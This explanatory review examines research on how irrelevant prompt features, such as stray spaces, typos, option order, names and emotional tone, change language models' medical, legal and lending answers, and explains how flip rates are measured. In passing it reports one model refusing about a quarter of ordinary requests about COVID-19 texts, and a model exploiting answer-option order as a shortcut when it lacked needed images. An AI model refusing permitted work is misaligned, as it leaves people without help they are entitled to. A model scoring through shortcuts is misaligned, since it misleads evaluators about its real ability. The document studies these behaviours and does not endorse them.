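# Sensitivity to irrelevant prompt features as evidence against using language models in medicine, law and finance

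## What is the argument, and which prompt features are irrelevant?

Hospitals use large language models to draft clinical notes and sort patients' messages, lawyers use them in their daily work, and financial firms are trying them on credit and compliance tasks. A common objection to these uses is that a typing error, the order of the options in a list or an applicant's name can change what a model recommends, even though the case is the same. Such features are irrelevant because they should not affect the answer, on logical, professional or legal grounds. Critics take this sensitivity as evidence that the models are unfit for fields where professionals must decide each case on its merits.

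A fictional patient, a 51-year-old woman with stage IIIB melanoma who started immunotherapy a month ago, writes that she has a rash on her arms and legs and asks whether it is a side effect or something else to worry about. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) gave messages like hers to four models (GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med), first as written and then with a few blank spaces or line breaks inserted at random. The wording and clinical details stayed the same. Averaged over many messages, the advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed about 6 percentage points more often with the added white space than when the researchers ran the original again. Newer models have since replaced the four tested. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, Gourabathina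 discovered by accident, while swapping the gender of patients, that stray white space also changed the answers.

The prompt is everything the model receives: the operator's instructions, the patient's record and the message itself. From it the model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the answer repeatable but often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model released that year, received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different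 texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because servers process many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and the resulting tiny differences occasionally change which token is picked.

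A changed answer after a changed prompt proves little by itself, because answers can also differ by chance. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the prompt that leaves the facts of the case and the question the same. Researchers look for an effect of the perturbation beyond what chance would produce. A flip is a difference in the model's decision on the same case between two runs or two versions of the prompt.

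### The argument step by step

Written out, the objection has five steps:

1. The model's answer to a case changes when feature F of the prompt changes.
2. F has no bearing on the merits of the case.
3. So the model's decision rests partly on something other than the merits.
4. A regulated decision, such as a medical, legal or lending decision, must rest on the merits.
5. So nobody should deploy the model to make it.

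Step 3 follows only if F caused the change. If the model would have flipped on a second run anyway, the complaint is about randomness rather than F. Step 3 also leaves open how much of the decision depends on F. When two treatments are about equally good, a stray space may switch the model from one to the other without harming anyone. A model that sends a patient with a clear emergency home because of a stray space has a much more serious defect, but both cases satisfy premise 1.

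The step from 4 to 5 is the largest. It assumes that the alternative to the model does better and that no safeguard would fix the fault. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author of the white-space study, drew a milder conclusion. She told MIT News that the work is "strong evidence that models must be audited before use in health care". Under that requirement, a model that passed an audit could still be used.

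Each premise therefore needs its own evidence. Testing premise 1 requires a way to measure sensitivity, and experiments on how much wording, option order, names and demographic labels change medical, legal and financial answers. Premise 2 depends on what "irrelevant" means. Premise 4 depends on what current rules require, and a strict reading of it would make stability a necessary condition for any legal use. The unstated assumption about alternatives depends on whether doctors, judges and lenders are steadier than the models. To reach 5, a critic also has to show that models whose answers flip more in tests also fail more in use, and say what rate of flips is too high for deployment.

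### Fairness, reliability and validity

People who make this argument often have different wrongs in mind, and the evidence that supports one of them may do nothing for another.

The fairness version of the argument is that like cases deserve like treatment. If two patients have the same illness but get different advice because one of them types badly, that is unfair, even if a doctor could defend either piece of advice alone. It is worse when the irrelevant feature is associated with a particular group of people. Gourabathina and colleagues chose their perturbations with this in mind, using typos and extra spaces to imitate patients with limited English or little skill with computers, and hedged phrasing to imitate patients with health anxiety. If extra spaces flipped answers equally often in both directions and for everyone, the result would still be objectionable, but the fairness complaint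 would be much weaker because no group would consistently lose.

The reliability version is about errors that nobody can foresee. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows its standard from aviation, nuclear power and car making. It splits reliability into consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (stability when conditions change), predictability (whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (a limit on how bad a failure can be). Engineers in these industries prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. A clinic has the same reason to do so, because it can send messages about skin conditions to a nurse if the model is weak on them, but it can't plan around a weakness triggered by a double space. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which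 carry out tasks by taking actions, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A high accuracy score therefore doesn't answer this version of the objection. Perfect stability wouldn't be enough either, since a model could give the same wrong answer every time.

The validity version of the argument targets the test scores that vendors and researchers cite as evidence of skill. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) borrow a term from psychology, where a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Licensing exams work as proxies for a young doctor's readiness because examiners have refined them over decades of watching human candidates. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the same exams are valid proxies for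 a language model's readiness.

Sensitivity to an irrelevant feature is one sign that a score comes from something other than the ability being tested. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the accompanying image. With the images removed, GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, still got 37.7% right, where guessing would give 20%. When they also shuffled the answer options, its score fell to 32.0%, a loss of ten questions, which suggests that part of its success came from the order of the options. With the images in place, shuffling did not lower the score, which went from 66.3% to 70.9%, a rise that Gu and colleagues think may be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model uses shortcuts when it lacks the information it needs, but it gives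 little reason to think that option order misleads the model when the information is there.

Irrelevant prompt features can also change how models rank. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) perturbed eight general benchmarks for a set of models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that a single perturbation changed the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases. A hospital that picked the top scorer might have picked another model if the test had used different spacing. Still, the validity version of the argument only gives a buyer reason to distrust the score and ask for a better test. It leaves open how the model would do with real patients.

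### Logical, professional and legal irrelevance

Premise 2 is safest when F is logically irrelevant. The order of options A to D does not affect which diagnosis is correct, whatever one believes about medicine. The only worry is that the perturbation also changes something relevant, as when a typo garbles a drug name or a dose. Romanou and colleagues accept a perturbation only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing that a reader needs to reach it. They had a language model check samples of every type and three human experts check the riskiest ones, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

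A feature is professionally irrelevant if practitioners judge that it should not affect their decisions. On this view, a competent doctor would not let a patient's exclamation marks or slang alter the treatment. Such judgements are only as reliable as the profession's current knowledge, and researchers have to decide case by case which features are irrelevant. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) wanted to treat gender as irrelevant in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, so they first excluded every case that involved ovarian or prostate cancer, sex-specific organs, menstruation or pregnancy. They also turned case descriptions into simulated conversations and summaries, and acknowledged that these formats may hide or play down clinical information. A model that changes its answer after reading such a summary may be responding sensibly to having less information, so the change is weak support for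 premise 2.

Legal irrelevance is different because a legally irrelevant feature can still be predictive. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on the basis of race. Even if race improved a lender's forecasts of default, the lender would have to leave it out. Here, a feature has "no bearing on the merits" because the law excludes it, whether or not it is predictive.

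The law does not always treat protected traits as irrelevant. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, note that US federal law generally prohibits discrimination on these traits but allows many exceptions, and sometimes requires different treatment. In one of their test questions, a clothing store bans employees from wearing anything on their heads. The store may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it can't treat a hijab the same way, because employers must make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. A model that treated the two alike would be wrong even though its answers were consistent.

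### Hard cases: sex and an anxious tone

In medicine, a patient's sex is hard to classify as irrelevant, even after reproductive conditions are filtered out. In one sample message from *The Medium is the Message*, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need a medicine to prevent strokes. The score that cardiologists long used for this decision in atrial fibrillation adds a point for female sex, but in 2024 the European Society of Cardiology recommended a version without that point. Whether a model should change its answer when "female" becomes "male" in such a message therefore depends on which guideline the doctor follows.

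Tests can also err in the opposite direction, by rewarding models for ignoring differences that matter. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rested on the idea that groups should be treated identically. Their own benchmark pairs questions where a group difference should change the answer with questions where it should not, so a model cannot score well by ignoring groups altogether. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models do badly on the questions where difference matters because they fall back on equal treatment as the easier rule, even though they may be able to recognise the difference. Prompting ten models to identify the relevant difference before deciding improved their results. When a test swaps a name or label in a prompt, an unchanged answer should count as a pass only if the correct answer is also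 unchanged.

Tone is even harder to classify, because worry can be a kind of symptom report. Staff at an Australian health service asked the caregivers of more than 24,000 children whether they were worried that the child was getting worse. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 6.9% of the children with a worried caregiver went on to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. After adjustment, caregiver worry was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was. Mills called this worry "important clinical information" in Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health*.

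This only partly defends a model that changes its advice when a patient sounds upset. The caregivers answered a direct question about the child's condition, which is content. The "colorful" version of the melanoma patient's message merely opens with "Oh god" and ends its first sentence with an exclamation mark. The "uncertain" version is more doubtful as a perturbation, because "I think I've developed a rash" is arguably weaker evidence of a rash. If distress is a warning sign, it should lead models to recommend more care, yet in the experiment colorful language raised the share of patients whom the models wrongly told to manage at home. Newer models still react to emotional wording. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), it cut GPT-5's score on one measure by 39%, the largest drop among four leading models, though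 all four held up equally well on a separate test of recognising urgent cases.

### What a flip can cause

The same flip can be trivial or disastrous, depending on what happens before the answer affects someone. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its severity. They leave risk out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

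When a model decides on its own to deny a claim or close an account, no one reviews the decision before it takes effect, so an irrelevant feature of the prompt that changes the model's answer also changes the outcome for somebody. When a model advises a doctor or lawyer, the professional may catch the error. This is a real safeguard, but the professional sees only one answer and has no way of knowing that a cleaner copy of the message would have produced another. Members of the public who take advice directly from a model lack even that safeguard. New York City's chatbot for businesses, for example, gave illegal advice to people who were using it because they did not know the rules.

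Mistakes in back-office checks, such as a second look at billing codes, usually do little harm. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a clerk's time, though a missed error can go unnoticed for good. But a product's label isn't enough to tell how serious its mistakes could be. A tool that only sorts a clinic's inbox by urgency looks like back-office software, yet if the staff never reach the bottom of the list, its ranking determines whose messages go unanswered.

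## How is sensitivity measured?

Testers send a model two versions of each case and compare its decisions. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decisions differ. Some flips are due to chance, so testers also have to measure how often the model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

### Subtracting the model's own randomness

Suppose a model reads 1,000 patient messages and decides for each one, yes or no, whether the patient should see a doctor today. A tester sends every message a second time without changing a character, and 40 answers differ. This 4% is the repeat baseline. The tester then sends a reworded version of every message, and 90 answers differ from the first run, a flip rate of 9%. Subtracting the baseline leaves the net flip rate:

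net flip rate = flip rate under the perturbation − repeat baseline = 9% − 4% = 5 percentage points

Five percentage points of 1,000 cases is 50 cases, but nobody can say which 50, because chance alone would have produced some of the 90 flips. To learn whether the wording changed the answer to a particular message, the tester has to send both versions many times and compare the most common answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) did this on a small scale, with two OpenAI models, ten questions and 20 runs per wording. Switching between two equivalent sets of instructions changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. Some of those five changes could still be due to chance, because a majority can change from one set of runs to the next when a question is close to a tie.

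The number of cases matters too. If the two counts are independent, the 5 points in the example have a margin of error of about 2 points either way. With 100 cases and the same rates, the margin would be about 7 points, so the tester couldn't rule out that rewording had no effect.

Repeat baselines can be much higher than 4%, even at temperature zero. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured one for GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, used as an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades or classifies text, including other models' output. For each of 500 prompts, GPT-4.1 compared the same two answers in every run and either picked the better one or called a tie. Rerunning the identical setup moved the total score by about one point out of 100 but changed 21.2% of the individual verdicts. Most of these changes were on close calls. A rerun changed 43.4% of the verdicts that a separate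 run had scored as exactly even, but only about 5% of those with the two largest margins. Some legal questions also get different answers from one run to the next.

When the two versions of a prompt differ in how random their answers are, the net flip rate depends on which version's baseline is subtracted. Yorke's default instructions told the judge to reason before giving a verdict, and an alternative asked for the verdict alone. Rerunning the alternative changed only 5.6% of the verdicts, while switching from the default to the alternative changed 41.6%. The net flip rate is therefore 20.5 points if one subtracts the default's baseline, 36.0 if one subtracts the alternative's, and 28.2 if one subtracts the average of the two.

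Using the average makes sense. For one yes-or-no case, let p be the probability that the model answers yes to the original prompt and q the probability that it answers yes to the reworded one.

- Chance that the two versions get different answers: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- Chance that a repeat gets a different answer, averaged over the two versions: p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)
- Difference: (p − q)²

The difference is zero when the wording has no effect on the probabilities and positive otherwise. If the tester repeats only the original prompt, the expected difference can be negative even though the wording matters, for example when p is 60% and q is 90%.

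### Which way the flips go

A flip rate does not measure whether the new answers are better or worse. If 45 of the 90 flips in the example go from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, accuracy does not change. A vendor who publishes only the accuracy on the two versions would report no effect, although 90 patients got different advice. If 70 flips go from right to wrong and 20 the other way, the flip rate is still 9%, but accuracy falls by 5 points.

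In Yorke's test, 105 verdicts changed between the first two runs, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the total barely changed.

The direction of the flips also helps to separate a real effect from chance. When a tester sends the identical prompt twice, the two runs differ only by chance, so flips from yes to no should be about as common as flips from no to yes. If rewording produces 60 flips toward staying at home and 30 toward seeing a doctor, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in well under 1% of tests.

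A tester needs a trusted answer to tell which flips are errors. In medicine the most worrying error is a reduced-care error, a flip toward less medical care when clinicians judged that more was needed. In the example, these errors are the messages that doctors marked "see a doctor today" but for which the model's answer changed from yes to no when the wording changed. Where professionals disagree about the right answer, as they often do in law, a tester can still count the flips but can't say how many did harm.

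### Twenty-five models and two wordings

The largest test built on this subtraction is *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which gave a benchmark of 880 items to 25 LLM judges. The judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with none from OpenAI. They decided whether statements were true, rated how coherent summaries were, and picked the better of two passages or responses. These tasks are similar to those of a triage or compliance tool that reads a text and returns one label from a short list, though they aren't medical or legal decisions.

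Each item came with two instructions that asked for the same thing. In one pair, the first began "Is this statement factually correct?" and the second "Is the following statement accurate?" The judge answered each instruction twice, which gave four decisions per item. The score for agreement between the two wordings is

JSS = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ δ(decision on wording A, decision on wording B)

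where δ is 1 if the two decisions are the same and 0 if they differ. JSS is therefore the share of items on which the decision survived rewording, or 1 minus the flip rate. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate the same share for repeats of the identical prompt and subtract:

ΔJSS = JSS (reworded) − JSS (repeated)

In the example of 1,000 messages, the two shares are 0.91 and 0.96, so ΔJSS, the negative of the net flip rate, is −0.05. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, so a judge that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings every time gets a perfect score of 1.0.

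| Task | Items | Possible answers | ΔJSS | Net flip rate | Clearly above 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | −0.181 | 18.1 points | Yes |
| Truth of a statement | 250 | Yes or no | −0.057 | 5.7 points | Yes |
| Better of two responses | 130 | A or B | −0.045 | 4.5 points | Not established |
| More relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | −0.034 | 3.4 points | Not established |

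The last column refers to the smallest effect that Bellibatlu and colleagues declared practically meaningful, a ΔJSS of 0.02 in either direction. They set this threshold after seeing the first judge's results and note that only coherence would pass at 0.05. The threshold is a research convention, and a limit for approving a product would need its own justification.

More than half of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. Merging the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) cut the net flip rate from 18.1 to 7.4 points, and most disagreements on the full scale were by one point. A tool that rates a patient's risk from 1 to 5 will probably show more flips than one that answers yes or no, even if the underlying judgement is equally steady. But a yes-or-no answer can hide a change, since it stays the same when the model's confidence falls from near certainty to just enough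 for a yes.

Rewording affected some judges much more than others. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B lost 33.2 points, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18.0 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2. A model's size was a poor predictor of its sensitivity. For example, the largest of three Qwen 3 models was no steadier on the relevance task than one a quarter of its size.

The 25 judges come from eight vendors, and Alibaba alone accounts for seven judges. Models from one vendor share training data, tuning methods and default settings, so a weakness in one is likely to appear in the others, and the judges' results are not independent. All four tasks passed the 2-point threshold when Bellibatlu and colleagues treated every judge as independent, but only two passed when they grouped the judges by vendor, which increased the standard errors by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. Their earlier study had tested three judges from one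 vendor and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of model. This turned out to be false when they tested more vendors; the earlier result had reflected the similarity of the three judges.

### Why a noisy model can look stable

Subtracting the repeat baseline removes randomness from the count, but it also makes very random models look better than they are. Two models might both answer yes 200 more times per 1,000 cases after a rewording. One is fully repeatable, and the new wording turns exactly 200 of its answers from no to yes. Its repeat baseline is zero, so its net flip rate is 20 points. The other's answers vary from run to run, and the new wording raises its chance of answering yes from 40% to 60% on every case. It flips on 48% of cases when the prompt is repeated and 52% when it is reworded, so its net flip rate is only 4 points. Counting flips in each direction separately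 would show the net shift of 200 answers in both models.

A model can have a low net flip rate and still give unstable ratings. On the coherence task, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its rating on 37.0% of items when given the same prompt again and on 37.2% when the wording changed. The difference, its net flip rate, is 0.2 points, the lowest of all 25 judges on that task.

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret any result where the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of repeated prompts. They adopted this threshold after a pilot in which a wrongly set parameter lowered self-agreement to 0.864 and the effect of wording disappeared. Eleven of 98 combinations of judge and task fell below the threshold. Excluding them affects the results, because self-agreement is also one of the two terms in the subtraction. With the eleven included, the loss on coherence shrinks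 from 0.181 to 0.158 and the loss on relevance grows from 0.034 to 0.039, but the main conclusions stay the same.

The software around a model can also change its repeat baseline. The team sent the coherence items to Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, and then in batches of fifty through an agent harness, a program that runs the model as an agent. With the harness, self-agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684. The share of ratings that changed with the wording rose from 21% to 44%, but the net flip rate fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points. A hospital that buys a product built on a model can't assume that test results for the bare model apply to the product.

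### Tests that create their own flips

A badly built test can produce flips that have nothing to do with the model. JudgeSense withdrew its first version after review and describes what was wrong with it. Its 75 items had been typed into the program but were described as taken from existing benchmarks. In every comparison of two texts the better one came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. One instruction also asked whether a text contained errors, which reversed the meaning of YES and NO. A judge that answered correctly under both wordings therefore gave opposite answers, and the test counted this as a flip. Every judge had nearly the same flip rate, which suggested a fault in the test.

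The rebuilt version also had problems before release. In one draft, the pair of wordings assigned to an item gave away the correct answer, and the usual checks of labels and averages missed it. The paper recommends that, before looking at any model's scores, researchers calculate the score of a rule that needs no understanding, such as "always choose A" or "always choose the longer text".

Verifying that two wordings mean the same thing is harder. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to check that both instructions in a pair allow the same answers and that neither reverses the question. Nobody independently judged whether the 40 pairs ask for the same judgement, and they acknowledge that they assumed this. Romanou and colleagues checked 2,400 samples and found that their perturbations had damaged the meaning in only five. In some of those, the perturbation had split a phrase such as "greater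 than" or removed a small word that linked two quantities, and a similar error in a prescription could change the dose.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a correlation of −0.11, indistinguishable from zero, between how close two wordings were in meaning and how stable the verdict was, so testers can't assume that closer wordings will produce fewer flips. The names of the possible answers can also matter. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a judge to sort research questions into defined categories and measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was at least 0.90 across repeated runs, about 0.70 after an equivalent rewrite of the instructions, and about 0.56 when neutral codes replaced the category names but the definitions stayed word for word the same. A critic would call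 that last drop a flaw, but a defender could reply that a name like "urgent" gives a reader information that the code "L1" doesn't.

### Average and worst-case wording

With more than two wordings there are two natural ways to count. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, write out both for a case with K paraphrases:

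- Average: the share of the K paraphrases that change the original answer.
- Any flip: 1 if at least one of the K paraphrases changes the original answer, otherwise 0.

The share of cases that flip at least once grows with the number of paraphrases. If each of ten paraphrases has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the average is 5%, but about 40% of cases flip at least once. In Yorke's 17 runs of GPT-4.1 with eight sets of instructions, the verdict changed at least once for 73.6% of the prompts, compared with 21.2% between two runs of the default setup. A headline that gives only the larger figure, without the number of attempts, is misleading.

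Whether the average or the worst result across wordings is the better measure depends on who controls the wording and how much harm a bad answer can do. A patient normally sends one message, so the average is a fair estimate of the risk if the test wordings resemble what patients write. The worst case matters more when people can try several phrasings and keep the one that works, as someone disputing a rejected insurance claim might. It also matters more when a single bad answer can kill someone.

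Older measures of sensitivity make the same choice. Sclar and colleagues used the gap between the best and worst average score across prompt formats in 2023, which is a worst-case measure. ProSA, from 2024, takes the difference in correctness between every two wordings of a question and averages it, as *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) sets out. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, looked at probabilities instead of final answers:

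ψ = (1 / N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 / Lⱼ) × |log (P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ))|

Here N is the number of wordings, yⱼ is the model's answer to wording xⱼ, and Lⱼ is that answer's length in tokens. The formula sums over every pair of wordings to measure how much an answer's probability changes when the wording changes. POSIX is the average of ψ over the questions in a dataset. It can detect a change before the decision flips, but it needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Chatterjee and colleagues tested only small open models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

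### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, wanted to know how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording and how much from hard questions. They mark each answer Y as right (1) or wrong (0) and split its variance, a measure of how spread out the results are, into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

D stands for the question and P for the perturbation. The first part measures how much the model's accuracy on each question, taken across all versions of the prompt, differs from question to question. The second part measures how much the result varies between versions of the same question, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. It was roughly half for most of the open models and more than 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

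A model can have a brittleness score of 50% even when far fewer than half its answers change. A model that gets 80 questions right in every version, 10 wrong in every version and 10 right half the time has a brittleness score of 20%. If it improves so that it always gets right the 10 questions it always got wrong, and nothing else changes, the score rises to 53%, although the same 10 questions are unstable. Better models can therefore look more brittle, and Romanou and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks that have become too easy.

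The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret. The table shows the average drop across six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points, under the most harmful perturbation of each type.

| Type of perturbation | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing, missing or split words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 |
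| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These are worst-case figures within each type, and some of the perturbations were severe. The default setting for typos gave every word a 50% chance of containing one, and few patients or clerks make that many. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to a minimum, so the results don't show how it performs with more reasoning. Its losses also varied widely between benchmarks, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 17 points for changes to words. Claude and GPT-5 both date from 2025 and have newer successors. The team's finding that model rankings changed came from the six open models alone, so it doesn't show that typos would reverse the order of Claude and GPT-5.

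Reasoning step by step before answering made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to typos, missing small words and extra spaces in prompts. Accuracy rose overall, but these perturbations still lowered it by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without the reasoning. They also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as rated by GPT-5. The team suggests that reasoning protects the answer mainly when the perturbation hasn't already damaged the reasoning.

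The main weakness of the method is that the team ran each version of each question only once. Without repeats, any randomness in the model is counted in the part attributed to wording, so the team calls this part an upper limit on the effect of wording. They assume that the randomness is small, which may be true of exam questions with a clear answer. But it can be large on close calls, as the reruns of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero show.

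### Is sensitivity a scoring artifact?

Some apparent flips come from how the tester reads the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this accounts for much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and scored the results in two ways.

A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to ignore what the model writes and look at the probability it assigns to each option letter. This is unreliable when a template leads the model to start its reply with something other than the letter. If the prompt asks for the sentence "I have chosen option B", the most likely first word is "I", and the probabilities of the letters at that point are a poor guide to the model's answer. The alternative is to let the model write its reply and have an LLM judge compare it with the answer key.

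When answers to a set of school science questions were scored by probabilities, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model from 2024, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but twelve values with so small a standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5, so the intended figure is probably 1.7.) Two older models, Llama 2 and the first Mistral 7B, also became much steadier under the judge, which suggests that the improvement came from the change in scoring and not just from newer models being less sensitive. A judge isn't always necessary, since on mathematics problems a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave equally steady results.

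Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that a judge may itself be sensitive to wording, so the problem could move from the model to the judge. That is a minor worry in this experiment, because comparing a response with a known answer is much easier than rating coherence, and the judge's marks agreed closely with those of three human annotators (kappa of 0.92).

Newer tests still have scoring problems. On the relevance task, the program couldn't read Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies on 33% of attempts under one set of wordings and 12% under the other, so Bellibatlu and colleagues do not treat the model's apparent loss there as evidence about wording. Sonnet also refused 24.7% of the requests in that task, which used texts about COVID-19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave refusals out because the model made no judgement, but they point out that a change of wording can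 itself cause a refusal. Depending on what the missing answers would have been, Sonnet's agreement across wordings could lie between 49% and 75%. For a tool that sorts patients' messages, it makes more sense to count a refusal as a separate decision, since the patient gets no advice.

The strongest evidence against dismissing prompt sensitivity completely comes from Hua and colleagues' own data. Human annotators marked the replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with each question asked in all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly in every template or incorrectly in every template. The share ranged from 88% on short factual questions to 52% on very hard science questions. The other 27% were answered correctly in some templates and incorrectly in others, and no rigid scoring rule was involved.

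This is compatible with the tiny standard deviations, because average accuracy stays level when about as many answers improve as get worse. The figure also counts every question that changed between right and wrong at least once across 12 templates, so the rate for any two templates is lower. If just one of the 12 templates gives a different result on each unstable question, two randomly chosen templates disagree on about 4.5% of all questions, and the annotators' overall agreement implies that the true figure is at most about 9%. Part of that may be randomness, since the study didn't measure how often results change when the same prompt is repeated. Scoring errors explain the largest swings in the early studies, but several questions in a hundred still changed between right and wrong from one template to another.

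## How far do wording, typos and option order move medical answers?

*The Medium is the Message*, the 2025 study that added stray white space, is still the most detailed test of wording and typing in patients' messages. Gourabathina and colleagues drew on two collections. OncQA has 100 summaries of cancer patients, written by GPT-4, each paired with a patient's question. r/AskaDocs has 175 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms to doctors. After the team removed cases in which sex matters medically, 61 remained from OncQA and 147 from r/AskaDocs.

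The researchers changed every message in nine ways. Simple programs made five of the changes: replacing full stops with exclamation marks, putting everything in capitals, putting everything in lower case, corrupting 3% of the characters with typos, and inserting blanks or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. Llama 3 8B, the smallest of the four tested models, made the other four. It swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hedges such as "maybe", or added colourful language such as "good heavens".

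The models replied in free text, and the team used Llama 3 8B to extract three decisions from each reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should get a test, referral or other medical resource. The team used a temperature of 0.7 and ran the original messages several times to measure the repeat baseline. The table shows the average increase over that baseline, in percentage points.

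| Decision | All flips | Flips toward less care | Reduced-care errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Come in for a visit | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Get a test or referral | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

In advice about visits, flips toward less care rose by more than flips overall, so flips toward more care must have become rarer. On average, then, the perturbations pushed this advice toward less care rather than only adding noise. Gourabathina and colleagues are more cautious, and say they want to show that responses change, not that any particular change will reliably occur.

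Colourful language had the largest effect, raising the flip rate on managing at home by 12.9 points and reduced-care errors by 5.9. But the number of flips is a poor guide to harm. Typos raised the flip rate by 7.0 points and reduced-care errors by only 1.8, while writing everything in lower case, as many people do on a phone, raised the flip rate by 6.0 points and reduced-care errors by 4.6.

The averages are less exact than they look. The nine published results for managing at home have a simple average of 7.7 points for flips and 3.6 for reduced-care errors, so the paper probably weights them. The team also subtracted only the original message's baseline. Suppose a model recommends a visit in 90% of runs and rewording lowers this to 80%. That message adds 8 points to the net flip rate under the team's method, but it would add only 1 point if the team had subtracted the average of the original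 and reworded messages' baselines. Flips toward less care are easier to interpret. In this example they rise by 9 points, close to the true change of 10.

### Why accuracy stayed level

Overall accuracy on the patient messages did not change, even though reduced-care errors rose. Both can happen when a model starts to send more people home. Suppose 60 of 100 patients need care, and a model gives the right advice to 50 of them and to 30 of the other 40, for an accuracy of 80%. After a perturbation, it sends home four more patients who need care and four more who don't. Its accuracy is still 80%, but its reduced-care errors have risen from 10 to 14.

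The models did worse for women than for men on several measures. With white space added, they made about 7% more errors for female patients. Their advice about visits changed more often for women under most perturbations, and they more often wrongly failed to recommend a visit for women. Their advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but they still told more women who needed care to stay home. The gaps also appeared when the team removed the gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender and grouped patients by the guess. These comparisons are between different patients with different complaints, so some of the gap may come from the cases.

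### Diagnosis and conversation

The team also tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, mostly from questions for the US medical licensing exam. They left out the two tone changes because clinicians, not patients, had written the cases. The other seven perturbations lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when the models received each case as a written description, 6.9 as a single question and answer with a simulated patient, 7.6 as a longer conversation, and 7.2 as a summary of that conversation.

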